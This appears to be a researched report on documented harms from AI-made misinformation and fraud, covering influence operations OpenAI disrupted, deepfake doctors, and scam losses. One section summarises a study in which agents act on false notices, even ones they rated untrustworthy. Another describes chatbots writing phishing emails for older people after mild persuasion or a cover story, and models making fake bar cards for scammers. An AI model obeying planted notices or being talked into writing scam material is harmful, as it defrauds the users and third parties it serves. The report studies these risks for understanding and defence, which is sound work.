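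Neither campaign reached many people. OpenAI rated "Tech and Tariffs" Category 1, and CyberScoop reports that the two campaigns were rated 1 and 2. CyberScoop also notes that OpenAI is not neutral because it wants to build data centres, though the company doesn't claim that foreign propaganda is behind American opposition to them.

A Russian operation from August was more elaborate. It promoted the International Burke Institute, supposedly a community of experts in Israel, which published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of 36 articles it sampled from the institute's website were copies of work published elsewhere. One was a real study of migration that the site credited to a professor of food science. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed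 Reputations*, the institute also listed UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the site. Typical posts had few views, although related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category 3.

### Dark Clark and the invented journalists

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had closed accounts behind two larger operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the Russian one "Dark Clark" and the Iranian one "Bogus Bylines". Dark Clark aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. OpenAI rated it Category 5, the highest it has given to an operation it disrupted.

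Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports for an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use its models to create material for the campaign. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) lists fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings as exceptions, and some of these circulated online. Some of the operation's false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

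Local researchers did much of the remaining work, apparently without knowing that their employers were Russian. The operators hired and paid them, and used the false name Mia Clark to run the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for research on India's relations with Latin America. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, says the centre published more than 60 articles, many of them original research. OpenAI called it the most complex front identity it had disrupted, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

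An episode in Peru shows how real news outlets came to carry the operation's material:

1. **The instruction.** The operators claimed that in May 2026 they wrote to schools in Lima from an email address that seemed to belong to the regional education authority. They told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose followers many Poles blame for massacres.
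2. **The events.** According to the operators' reports, some schools obeyed and sent back photographs.
3. **The coverage.** Articles about the events appeared in Peruvian and Polish media and accused Ukraine of spreading extremism.
4. **The reaction.** Some of the articles included a response from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

OpenAI confirmed that the articles exist, but the evidence for the first two steps comes from people who also falsely took credit for other events. If the schools did hold the events, a journalist who called a school would have heard that the story was true. The deception was about who had arranged it, which checking each statement in the article would not have revealed.

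The politician's response probably helps explain the Category 5 rating. The evidence for the coverage is stronger than it was for Stop News, because anyone can look up the articles. No one knows how many readers came to think worse of Ukraine.

The operators of Bogus Bylines invented seven Western journalists, used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and sent pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 of the articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. Small outlets probably welcome a polished article and have little time to investigate its author. A quick check might have helped, since Instagram showed that the account of one "American freelance writer" was based in Iran.

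The same operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the comments Category 2 and the articles Category 4. The operators, model and subject were the same in both cases, but the articles spread further because editors gave them access to an established audience, which the comments lacked.

*Bot Mutiny* reports that OpenAI sees the same pattern across the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years. Operations that placed content in real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. The Breakout Scale exaggerates this pattern, because it puts any operation that gets into mainstream media in at least Category 4, however few people read the article. *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025) describes an earlier case, in which news sites in Latin America published Spanish-language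 articles that a probably Chinese operation had generated with ChatGPT.

### What a provider cannot see

A provider's records cover only its own servers, so OpenAI's investigators have to search elsewhere for matching posts. The investigators also miss whatever the operators write without ChatGPT. For example, OpenAI's models did not write the Burke Institute's articles, and they apparently did not write the posts in which fake accounts linked to "Tech and Tariffs" falsely claimed that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. OpenAI acknowledges in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it is only one part of the world of AI.

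Social media companies know which accounts posted something and how many people saw it, but usually not which model wrote it. Combining this data with AI companies' records would show how much of an operation's audience saw content from a model. Neither kind of company can count the people who read the same story in a news article.

The operations that OpenAI catches may also be unrepresentative. Dark Clark's operators pasted their internal reports into ChatGPT, which gave OpenAI's investigators a detailed record of their plans. A more careful group could run an open-weight model on its own computers and leave no such record. OpenAI notes that a Chinese strategy for covert online operations emphasises this approach. The low ratings of most known operations are therefore good evidence about the groups caught using ChatGPT, but weaker evidence about others.

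### When a machine reads it first

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. They turn the question into a search, read some of the pages they find and write a summary. A false page can therefore influence an answer even if no person has ever visited it.

Planting articles for chatbots to find works best where little else has been written. Suppose a seller invents a name for a supplement and publishes 20 articles praising it. At the average cost Huang and colleagues measured, a model could write all 20 for 29 cents. A search for the name will find only the seller's pages, and the chatbot may have only its general knowledge to check them against. The person who asks the chatbot may never learn that its sources all came from the seller.

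In the June 2026 test of election claims, the models did worse on claims that journalists had covered less. That fits this account, but the test didn't isolate the effect of search. Neither that test nor NewsGuard's audits show how often an ordinary user gets a false answer, which also depends on what people ask.

AI agents are models with access to tools such as email, a calendar or a payment system. They raise a different problem because an agent that follows a false notice can cause harm even if no person believes the notice.

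In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 196 false notices. Some 79 notices asked for passwords or payments, as familiar scams do, and the other 117 gave false information about schedules, places or procedures. Each model rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7, then received a set of simulated tools and a user's request to act on the notice. The researchers counted an action as harmful if the model issued a complete command that would have done what the notice asked. In a separate run, they skipped the rating.

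| Model | Acted without rating the notice | Acted after rating it | Acted on notices it had rated 3 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 75% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91% | 83% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 97% | 72% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 48% | 29% | 27% |

The last column shows that a model can rate a notice as untrustworthy and still follow its instructions. Even so, the rating step reduced harmful actions by 15 percentage points on average. Agents in ordinary use don't normally rate each message, so the first column may be closer to what would happen in practice.

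Some of these actions were due more to the user's request than to trust in the notice. When the user did not directly ask them to act, the models carried out fewer harmful actions, but also fewer legitimate ones. Obvious signs of a scam lowered the models' ratings but did not reliably stop them from acting.

The results don't measure how often the best current agents fail. Four of the five models are fairly small open-weight ones, and the fifth, Gemini 3.6 Flash, did much better. The tools were also simulated, so no real bank or website had a chance to block a payment.

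A short warning about misinformation reduced harmful actions in four of the five models. Gemini's rate of harmful actions fell from 29% to 7%, but it also correctly completed only 48% of genuine requests, down from 89%. An assistant that ignores half of its user's genuine notices would miss deadlines and appointments, so few people would keep the warning on.

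## What harm to health has been documented?

There is stronger evidence that people see AI-made health content than that it injures them. Counts from TikTok and YouTube show that people who look for health advice see a great deal of AI-made content. Many doctors have found deepfakes of themselves selling remedies, and some patients have tried to buy the products. Confirmed injuries are rare, partly because few people are in a position to notice them.

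### What people see

On July 27, 2026, the Guardian reported that AI-generated doctors were spreading dubious advice on TikTok and drawing millions of views. The figures came from *1 in 5 top TikTok videos in life impacting industries*, a study by the British marketing agency Hallam. The agency opened a new TikTok account to reduce the influence of past viewing, then ran 25 searches on health, money, education, careers and public information. Of the 1,198 top videos it collected, 235 (20%) showed signs of AI. In the health searches, the share was 40%.

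That 40% is an average of five searches. Hallam found signs of AI in 84% of the top videos for "health tips", compared with 44% for "fitness", 28% for "doctor advice", 24% for "nutrition tips" and 18% for "mental health tips". Without "health tips", the average would be about 29%.

The study measured whether the videos used AI, not whether their claims were true. Reviewers watched each video for signs of AI, such as synthetic voices, odd visual details, repetitive scripts and AI-generated music. They could therefore count a video of a nurse giving sound advice if it had an AI-generated soundtrack, and they would miss a fake with no noticeable signs.

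TikTok objected that the research came "from a marketing agency with commercial interests" and did not accurately reflect the platform, according to The Next Web's *AI-generated ‘doctors’ peddling fake cures on TikTok are a ‘huge danger’*. Hallam does have an interest in the subject, and its report includes advice for brands, but TikTok did not identify an error in the count when it objected. A bigger limitation is that search results on one new account may differ a lot from ordinary users' personalised feeds.

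Some of the videos were certainly false. Patient Safety Learning, a British charity, lists claims that microwaving food in plastic, using deodorant and sleeping next to a phone cause cancer, all of which Cancer Research UK has refuted. The most popular AI videos about health averaged 2.5 million views. Across all of Hallam's subjects, however, AI videos had 36% fewer likes but 9% more shares than other videos, so the study does not clearly show that AI makes a video more popular. TikTok deleted the examples the Guardian sent it, according to *英国医学会：误导性的“AI医生”会对公共安全构成巨大威胁* (2026), IT之家's Chinese summary of the Guardian's report.

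Fact-checkers have found other large audiences. Science Feedback reported that two videos from one TikTok account had more than 14 million views. Besides the Facebook accounts it exposed in September, Maldita.es identified 25 verified Instagram accounts on which AI-generated people posed as health advisers. Their videos had more than 389 million views, according to *当“AI神医”涌入社交平台* (2026), an article from the Shanghai news outlet 澎湃新闻. These totals are views rather than people, and the fact-checkers chose the accounts because they looked fake.

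The Korea Health Promotion Institute, a public body under South Korea's health ministry, examined the 100 most viewed YouTube videos about older people's health from April 2026. 김 (2026) reports in *할머니, 건강 유튜브 봐요?* that 42 of them used AI and that 24 of those 42 featured a fake doctor or other fake expert. Real experts appeared in only six videos.

This count is more informative than Hallam's because it starts from the most-watched videos and separates fake experts from other uses of AI, but it still doesn't measure accuracy. After a member of parliament raised the matter, Google Korea reviewed 100 videos on 51 channels. It closed 10 channels for breaking YouTube's rules, which removed 31 videos, and added missing AI labels to 13 other videos. The closures suggest that the institute had found a real problem, though a channel can break YouTube's rules without giving dangerous advice.

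Health advice from real people is often wrong too. *Health Advice from Influencers Is So, So Bad* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an Australian study that found nutrition misinformation in 785 of 1,000 posts by 100 influencers on Instagram and TikTok. One influencer promoted apricot seeds, which contain dangerous amounts of cyanide, as a cure for cancer. An AI-made video may therefore replace a human-made one that is just as bad. The counts of AI-made health content are good evidence that it is common, but they don't show how much it has added to the false claims people see.

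### Doctors who found themselves selling cures

Better evidence of deception comes from doctors whose likeness appeared in advertisements, because some of them then met people who had believed the fakes.

Divya Perumal, an eye surgeon in Auckland, learned of a deepfake of herself in May 2026, when a member of the public sent her a link to a Facebook advertisement. It imitated a news interview in which she appeared to announce a treatment that could supposedly restore sight and to accuse her profession of hiding it. The interviewer was a copy of the journalist Mike McRoberts, who later interviewed the real Perumal. McRoberts reports in *Deepfake eye scam a ‘public safety risk’* that patients contacted her clinic to ask how to get the product. One was an elderly woman with end-stage glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. She had already tried to buy the product, but her bank refused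 the payment.

Jones (2026) reports in *Auckland ophthalmologist victim of deepfake video* that the scammers probably took their material from the 117 educational videos on the YouTube channel of Perumal's clinic. When banks blocked payments, the sellers asked patients to send their card details and told them the product was reserved for a limited time. Perumal was not certain that the product existed.

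Jones reported the fake to the police, New Zealand's online safety agency, the company hosting the seller's website and her professional bodies. Meta's reporting process did not work for her because it required the address of a Facebook post. The advertisement had none, since Facebook showed it only to selected users and sent them straight to an outside website. In early June, she said she still could not get Meta to take it down.

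Even when a fake appears in an ordinary post, removal can be slow. David Taylor-Robinson, the professor of child health whose likeness was used to sell menopause supplements, learned of the videos from a colleague's email in August 2025, according to Full Fact's *Revealed* (2025). TikTok agreed that the videos broke its rules, but at first it only limited their visibility. The Independent reports that TikTok later apologised for the mistake and deleted the videos and the account, by which time the videos had more than 365,000 views. Removal took six weeks from his complaint, according to eWeek's *AI Deepfakes of Real Doctors Flood Social Media With Health Misinformation*.

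François Marquis, head of critical care at Maisonneuve-Rosemont Hospital in Montreal, became well known for his public advice during the pandemic. He does not use social media and learned about the deepfakes of him from people who called him. Most of the ones he has seen promote supplements for joint pain, but others sell cancer treatments. *人工智慧深度偽造 魁省名醫兜售產品* (2026), a report from the Chinese-language Canadian news site 华侨网, describes a customer who came to the intensive care unit to demand a refund because his order had never arrived. Marquis said he was rather glad that the man had received nothing.

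Marquis reported the videos to Quebec's medical regulator and the Montreal police, but said he could do little else but denounce them publicly. *Deepfake doctors peddling bogus cures are becoming more convincing* (Pelley, 2026), a CBC report from the same month, found that Canadian doctors still had no clear way to get such videos taken down.

Ghent University Hospital in Belgium warned the public in August 2026 about deepfake videos in which its doctors seemed to recommend supplements and medicines. One of the doctors, Piet Hoebeke, went to the police, and the hospital discussed further legal steps with him. Newsmonkey's *UZ Gent waarschuwt voor AI-deepfakes* (2026) calls this the third major case in Belgium in six months. In an earlier case, a fake of a Leuven doctor promoted a homeopathic slimming product.

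Courts can force platforms to act, at least when the person impersonated is a famous doctor with lawyers. In October 2026, the Delhi High Court permanently barred social media accounts from using the heart surgeon Devi Shetty's likeness to sell fake cures for diabetes and high blood pressure. SmarterArticles' *Your Doctor Is Being Cloned* (2026) also reports that the court confirmed an earlier order requiring Meta and Google to remove the videos and disclose details of the accounts behind them.

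Almost all the known cases involve video, but one from Shanghai involves text. 彭 and 李 (2026) report in *科学与健康丨多方共治 向医疗领域AI造假“亮红牌”* that police there broke up an operation whose members had no medical background and used AI to mass-produce false medical articles to attract patients to in-person treatment. False articles may be harder to trace than videos of cloned doctors, because no real person has been impersonated and has reason to complain. The published cases therefore probably overstate the share of deception that uses a famous person's likeness.

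Together, these reports leave no serious doubt that the fakes deceive some people. The reports can't show what share of viewers believed the fakes, because nobody knows how many people saw each advertisement and dismissed it.

### Buying a cure and abandoning a treatment

The best-documented change in behaviour is buying or trying to buy something. The patient with glaucoma and the man in the intensive care unit both got as far as payment. CBC's earlier report *Quebec physicians warn of deepfake scams using their likeness to sell medications* quotes a doctor who calls such purchases the main issue. In the United States, Beth Holland paid $300 for a cream after seeing a deepfake of her own doctor recommend it for lipedema, a painful build-up of fat. SmarterArticles reports that the cream did nothing and that her card company refunded her.

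"Sofía Salud en Casa", an AI-generated woman with more than 240,000 followers on Instagram, recommends cheap home remedies, such as onion slices on the feet to draw out toxins and crushed ginger on the feet for knee pain. 澎湃新闻 reports that comments on the account suggest some followers have tried her remedies. The comments are weak evidence, since the account's owner can write or buy them. These remedies would do little harm unless they replaced proper care.

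Giving up a treatment that works is much more dangerous. In late 2024, a deepfake video showed Jonathan Shaw, an Australian diabetes specialist, saying that metformin, a standard diabetes drug, was not enough to manage the disease and calling doctors who prescribed it "idiots". InSight+, an Australian medical news site, reported that the video caused confusion among people with diabetes. Shaw's institute received dozens of calls, and many of his patients had seen the video.

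Patients took the video seriously enough to call a doctor about it, which is what they should do, but those calls aren't evidence that anyone stopped taking metformin. Someone who fully believed the video would have had less reason to call, so the people at greatest risk may not be among the callers.

New Zealand's diabetes society has raised the same concern. In the Otago Daily Times article *Fears deepfake adverts for medicines putting people at risk*, one of the society's doctors warned that people might stop taking prescribed drugs or use unsafe supplements, but did not report any patients who had done so.

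### Injuries

Very few published cases link a deliberate AI-made falsehood to a physical injury. In their October 2026 review, Baydili and colleagues found a significant shortage of evidence linking AI-generated misinformation, including medical deepfakes, to lasting changes in behaviour or clinical harm. Their review was selective, and they note that a gap in the literature they read does not prove that no research exists. The individual cases fit their conclusion. Perumal knew of no patient who had used the product sold in her name, and neither Marquis's visitor nor Holland reported an injury.

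The head of the American Medical Association calls physician deepfakes a public health and safety crisis, Axios reports. That is a reasonable view of the risk, given what the deepfake advertisements encourage, but nobody has documented enough injuries to confirm it.

The product itself might injure a patient, especially if no regulator has checked it. Summers reports in *Fake AI doctors used to promote one-star antifungal treatment* that AAP FactCheck found dozens of Facebook advertisements in which invented medical professionals promoted an unapproved antifungal pen. A patient might also be harmed by stopping a treatment that works. Glaucoma patients need lifelong treatment to protect their remaining sight, and lost sight does not come back. A patient who stopped using eye drops while waiting for a miracle cure could lose some vision even if the product never arrived.

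Doctors could easily miss both kinds. Medical records list the disease, and a doctor who sees a patient's glaucoma worsen may attribute it to age or forgotten drops. The patient may be too embarrassed to mention the video or may still believe it. By the time the damage shows, the advertisement has probably disappeared.

The numbers might also be too small to stand out. Suppose that 2.5 million different people watch a video telling them to stop taking a certain drug. If one in 50 takes the drug, one in 1,000 of those stops, and one in ten of those who stop becomes seriously ill, then

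2,500,000 × 1/50 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 5

Only the number of views is realistic here, as it matches the average for the most popular AI videos in Hallam's study. Five extra hospital patients across a whole country would not show up in health statistics. A hundred such videos with separate audiences would injure 500 people, and those injuries might still go unnoticed. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore good evidence that there has been no sudden, large rise in injuries, but small numbers of people could still be getting hurt regularly.

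### Chatbots' honest mistakes

One well-documented injury from a chatbot involved no known deception. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He developed bromide poisoning, with paranoia and hallucinations, and spent three weeks in hospital. The doctors never saw his conversation with the chatbot, so they could not tell exactly what it had advised or whether he had misunderstood it.

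Milder problems of this kind seem to be common. In Dutch research for Philips, a maker of medical equipment, three-quarters of health professionals had noticed patients using chatbots to look up information before an appointment. Seven in ten doctors had needed to correct such information at least once, according to Hart van Nederland's *AI steeds vaker gebruikt in zorg* (2026). The survey doesn't show how often chatbots mislead people, because a doctor who corrected one patient in a year would count the same as one who did it every day.

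Counting these unintended errors with the deepfakes would overstate the documented harm from deliberate deception. The two problems also need different remedies, because making a model more accurate should reduce unintended errors but can also help a scammer write a better advertisement. In a single case, it may be hard to tell the two apart, because a patient can't see whether the operator instructed the chatbot to give false answers.

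### What vaccine experiments suggest

There are few confirmed injuries, but experiments on vaccine misinformation give some idea of what harm is plausible. Researchers randomly assign who sees a false claim, so they can isolate its effect on people's intentions, which they can't do with patients' stories.

In their review, Baydili and colleagues cite an experiment in which Loomba and colleagues showed people in the United Kingdom and the United States misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines in September 2020. Among people who had said they would definitely accept a vaccine, intent to do so fell by about six percentage points in each country compared with people who saw factual information. Baydili and colleagues add that this doesn't establish that AI-made misinformation has an effect of the same size.

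A drop of six points means that about 60 people in every 1,000 became less firm in their plans. The invented calculation above assumed a far lower rate, with one person in 1,000 stopping a drug. The rate should be lower because people were still making up their minds about a new vaccine, whereas a patient on a long-term drug has a habit, a prescription and usually a doctor who would object. People also change their stated views more easily than their actions, as in the Google DeepMind experiment with supplements. One in 1,000 is still a guess, but the vaccine results suggest that it is not too high.

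Allen's research on Facebook found that unflagged links that encouraged doubt about vaccines had 46 times the impact of flagged misinformation on users' intentions to get vaccinated. The team first ran experiments with 18,725 people to measure how vaccine headlines changed their intentions. It then used the results to predict the effect of each link and weighted the predictions by how many users had seen it in early 2021. Flagged misinformation lowered intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per American user, while the unflagged links lowered them by 2.28 points. Across 233 million users, that is equivalent to about 117,000 and 5.3 million people, respectively, deciding against vaccination. The estimate covers intentions, so the effect on actual vaccinations was probably smaller.

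Many of the unflagged stories were accurate. One of the most widely seen, from the *Chicago Tribune*, accurately reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination and that officials were investigating, but a reader could easily conclude that the vaccine was likely to kill. About 55 million people saw the story on Facebook, roughly six times the total views of all the flagged misinformation.

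By these estimates, removing every link flagged as misinformation would have prevented only about 2% of the combined damage. The stories came from news outlets and other publishers before chatbots were widely used, and their success depended on audiences that a new account selling supplements does not have. But AI-made health videos now reach millions of people too. If the same pattern holds for them, a popular video that dwells on a drug's rare side effects could do more harm than an obscure one claiming that fruit cures cancer.

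## What harm to savings and markets has been documented?

Fraud losses are easier to count than damage to health because payments leave records and victims have a reason to report the fraud. But official records rarely show whether the criminals used AI, and almost never show which program they used or whether they had to bypass a safeguard.

### Official loss figures

The table gives the main American and British totals for 2025. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, gave its figures to Congress in *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). UK Finance, a trade body for banks, compiled the British figures from its members' records for its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026).

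| Source | All reported losses | Investment fraud | Losses linked to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | $20.9 billion | $8.6 billion | $893 million |
| FTC | $15.9 billion | $7.9 billion | No separate figure |
| UK Finance | £1.28 billion | £221.5 million | No separate figure |

The two American totals overlap because the FTC's database includes reports from the FBI's centre. More than half of the British total is unauthorised fraud, such as purchases with stolen card details, where nobody had to persuade the account holder to pay. Criminals tricked people into paying £576.4 million, up 19% on 2024. People lost another £316 million this way in the first half of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

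The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank counted €4.2 billion of payment fraud in the European Economic Area in 2024. They classify it by payment method and type of fraud, with no category for AI.

All the American figures are far too low, because most victims never report their losses. American consumers reported losing about $12 billion in 2024, but the FTC estimates that they could have lost as much as $195.9 billion.

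The FBI counted AI-related losses for the first time in its 2025 figures, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). They made up 4.3% of all losses. The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if it refers to AI. This misses victims who never realised that a voice was cloned, and probably includes people who lost money on a fake "AI trading robot" even if the criminals used no AI. The FBI says that many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI may be involved.

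Losses average about $40,000 in complaints that mention AI, compared with $20,699 in all complaints. Most of that gap exists because investment scams, which are unusually costly, account for 71% of the AI-related losses. Among investment complaints alone, the average is about $145,000 for those that mention AI and $118,500 overall.

The growth in fraud is also weak evidence about AI, because losses were already rising quickly before ChatGPT became public in the last weeks of 2022. Losses reported to the FTC roughly tripled between 2020 and 2022, from about $3 billion to nearly $9 billion.

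### Fake investments

Cryptocurrency investment scams caused the largest losses in the FBI's figures, at $7.2 billion in 2025. Criminals contact victims through a text message, an advertisement or a dating app, then move the conversation to a private messaging service. There they introduce the victim to a group of supposed experts, who recommend a fake trading platform. The platform displays invented profits, and the criminals may offer loans so the victim invests more. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the criminals demand taxes and fees, then disappear.

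Scammers can use a voice or video generator to make a celebrity or company boss appear to endorse an investment, and a language model to write the conversations that follow. The FBI says scammers use AI to produce thousands of conversations, each worded differently. Its figure of $632 million for investment scams that mention AI doesn't separate cloned faces from written messages, so nobody knows how much of the money depended on a language model.

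A conversation with a chatbot may influence investors as much as an endorsement does. In the Google DeepMind experiment, Gemini changed people's choices between invented funds more than one-sided information cards did. Criminals still have to find their victims first, and they often do so through the same advertising systems that sellers of fake cures use.

### Romance and recovery scams

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes in more detail how scammers use language models. OpenAI had closed accounts behind two operations that very likely originated in Cambodia. "Date Bait" was a romance scam aimed at young men in Indonesia. "False Witness" was a recovery scam, in which criminals offer to get back money the victim has already lost to another fraud.

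| Stage | "Date Bait" | "False Witness" |
|---|---|---|
| Attracting people | Advertisements and a logo for a fake dating service | Posts promoting fake law firms |
| Winning their trust | Flirtatious messages and news of prizes won by invented clients | Replies in the style of a lawyer, and fake bar membership cards |
| Taking their money | Messages pressing them to pay for a series of "tasks" | Instructions for sending cryptocurrency |
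| Running the operation | Translation between managers and workers, accounts and daily reports on each victim | Translation of messages to and from victims |

The Date Bait operators bought social media advertisements aimed at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. Men who clicked reached a chatbot posing as a receptionist, which asked what kind of woman and relationship they wanted, then sent them to the messaging app Telegram. Human workers took over some of the conversation there, using ChatGPT to write and translate. The men's payments grew with each task, and the operation's daily reports included estimates of how much the scammers could take from each man in a final demand. The scammers blocked each man once he had paid all he could.

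The scammers behind False Witness used ChatGPT mostly for translation. They claimed that the International Criminal Court supervised them, and one of their websites imitated the FBI's complaint centre. They promised to charge nothing until the victim had recovered all the money, then asked for fees and deposits in advance.

Both operations involved a language model, but OpenAI doesn't describe any technique for getting around its safeguards. Some of the tasks would look harmless on their own, such as translating a message or fixing a website. Others, such as making fake bar cards, were plainly deceptive, and the model did them anyway. In the receptionist case, an operator instructed a chatbot to mislead its users.

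The losses are uncertain. The scammers' own messages suggest that Date Bait dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, and that False Witness took thousands of dollars from individual victims. OpenAI could not verify either claim, and workers may exaggerate their results to please a manager, as the operators of political campaigns sometimes do. The FBI and at least one law firm that the scammers impersonated issued public warnings about False Witness, which is outside evidence that it was real.

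Other evidence suggests that such uses are routine. In Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, three people whom criminals had forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia said they regularly used ChatGPT there to translate, role-play and answer victims' questions convincingly.

Only a small share of the official losses from these scams is linked to AI. Americans reported losing $929 million to romance scams and similar abuses of trust in 2025, of which $19 million, or 2%, came from complaints that mentioned AI. More than $5 million went to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, sometimes with a cloned voice. British victims lost £39.2 million to romance scams, up 23% in a year. Americans who reported recovery scams had lost $1.4 billion, but the FBI warns that this total can include losses from the earlier fraud that made them seek help.

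### The phishing test

There is better evidence of bypassed safeguards from an experiment than from any of these crimes. In 2025, Reuters and Harvard University researcher Fred Heiding tested whether phishing emails written by chatbots would deceive older people.

The reporters had chatbots write several dozen emails and chose the nine that seemed most likely to succeed. The chatbots mostly refused when a request made the criminal purpose clear, but complied after mild persuasion or a simple cover story. The same request could also fail in one conversation and succeed in another a few minutes later. Meta AI wrote at least one of the tested emails without any bypass, in response to a request that openly stated the aim of defrauding people.

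Heiding and Lermen (2025) report in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* that 12 of 108 volunteers (11%) clicked a link in at least one email. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 18%. The volunteers had agreed to take part in a study about emails and received up to three within a few days, which may have made them more careful than usual. Choosing the best nine emails would have raised the click rate, though a real criminal could do the same.

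For comparison, Reuters cites the security company Proofpoint, whose clients send fake phishing emails to their own employees. Those emails succeeded 5.8% of the time. That rate is per email, whereas the 11% is per person. The older volunteers clicked on 12 of the 268 emails they received, or 4.5%, slightly below the companies' rate. The test included no human-written emails, so it doesn't show that chatbots write better phishing emails than people do. An earlier study led by Heiding did compare the two, with university students, and found that ChatGPT's emails could be as effective as human-written ones.

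The test also ended once a volunteer clicked the link, which led to a page explaining the study, so nobody knows how many would have gone on to enter their bank details. One volunteer, a retired doctor aged 85, had recently given his card number to a real scammer, but his bank blocked the $200 charge.

In a separate test, Heiding and Lermen sent six models 40 requests each for messages that would deceive older people. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. The other four (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Llama 4 and a DeepSeek model) each complied at least 70% of the time with at least one type of request. Developers have since released successors to all six models.

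### Impersonation inside firms

Companies make large payments on the instructions of a few people, so a criminal who can imitate one of them needs to deceive only one employee. In the best-known case, from early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a confidential transaction that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected phishing until they joined a video call with deepfakes of the finance chief and several colleagues. The employee then made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, about US$25.6 million.

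The attack used cloned faces and voices, and public accounts give no evidence that it involved a language model or a bypassed safeguard. The same is true of two confirmed cases from 2025. In Singapore, a finance director sent about US$499,000 after a video call with deepfakes of company executives, and police recovered the money. In Italy, criminals used a clone of the defence minister's voice to persuade the businessman Massimo Moratti to send nearly €1 million, supposedly to free kidnapped journalists. Police later traced and froze the money.

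Such cases are still a small part of this kind of fraud, at least as far as victims can tell. In 2025, American victims reported losing $3.05 billion to business email compromise, in which criminals take over or imitate a company's communications to redirect payments. Only 135 of the 24,768 complaints mentioned AI, and they accounted for $30.3 million, or 1% of the losses. One more payment the size of Arup's would add about 85% to that sum, so a change from one year to the next will be weak evidence of a trend.

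In Britain, losses to "CEO fraud", in which a criminal poses as a senior manager to get an employee to make a payment, fell to a record low in 2025. UK Finance attributes this partly to banks' investment in prevention and to better awareness among customers. Voice and video cloning became cheaper over the same period, so its availability alone evidently does not determine how much companies lose. However, the figures cover only fraud that British banks recorded, and a single successful video-call scam could reverse the fall.

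### A false picture and the stock market

Fraud takes money directly from a victim. False news can also cost people money by changing what they buy or sell, even if its author never contacts them.

On the morning of May 22, 2023, a picture that seemed to show smoke from an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter. Some accounts that shared it had paid verification badges, including one that posed as a feed from the news company Bloomberg. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell about 0.3%. The local fire department said there had been no explosion, and prices recovered within minutes.

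The companies in the index were worth roughly $35 trillion, so the 0.3% fall briefly reduced their value by about $105 billion. The actual harm was far smaller. Most shareholders kept their shares and had lost nothing once prices recovered. An investor who sold $10,000 of shares at the lowest point gave up about $30, and whoever bought them gained the same amount. The harm was limited to such transfers from hasty sellers to buyers during those few minutes. Someone who had planned the hoax could have bet on the fall in advance, but there is no public evidence that anyone did.

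The picture had the marks of an AI image generator. Nobody has established who made it or with which tool, so we don't know whether the maker bypassed a safeguard. A general request for smoke beside a government building might not have triggered one. Such a hoax also didn't require AI. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's trusted Twitter account and posted one short sentence saying that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 fell by about 1%, three times as much as in 2023, before recovering just as quickly.

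### Rumours and bank deposits

A false rumour about a bank could do more lasting damage, because a bank lends out most of its deposits and cannot repay everyone at once. If enough customers expect others to withdraw their money, each has good reason to withdraw first, even if the rumour is false.

Say No to Disinfo, a British group that works against disinformation, and the communications company Fenimore Harper showed 500 British bank customers AI-made false content about the safety of banks. In their study, published in February 2025, about a third of the customers said they were extremely likely to move their money after seeing the content, and another 27% said they were somewhat likely to. The researchers estimated that £10 of social media advertising could move as much as £1 million of deposits.

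Respondents said what they intended to do, but none of them withdrew money as part of the survey. A real customer might check the news, call the bank or forget about the rumour. The survey also showed the rumour to everyone, while a real one would have to spread. Both organisations work in this field and benefit when banks take the threat seriously, though that doesn't make their figures wrong. The estimate for advertising assumes that stated intentions predict behaviour, so it is best read as an upper limit.

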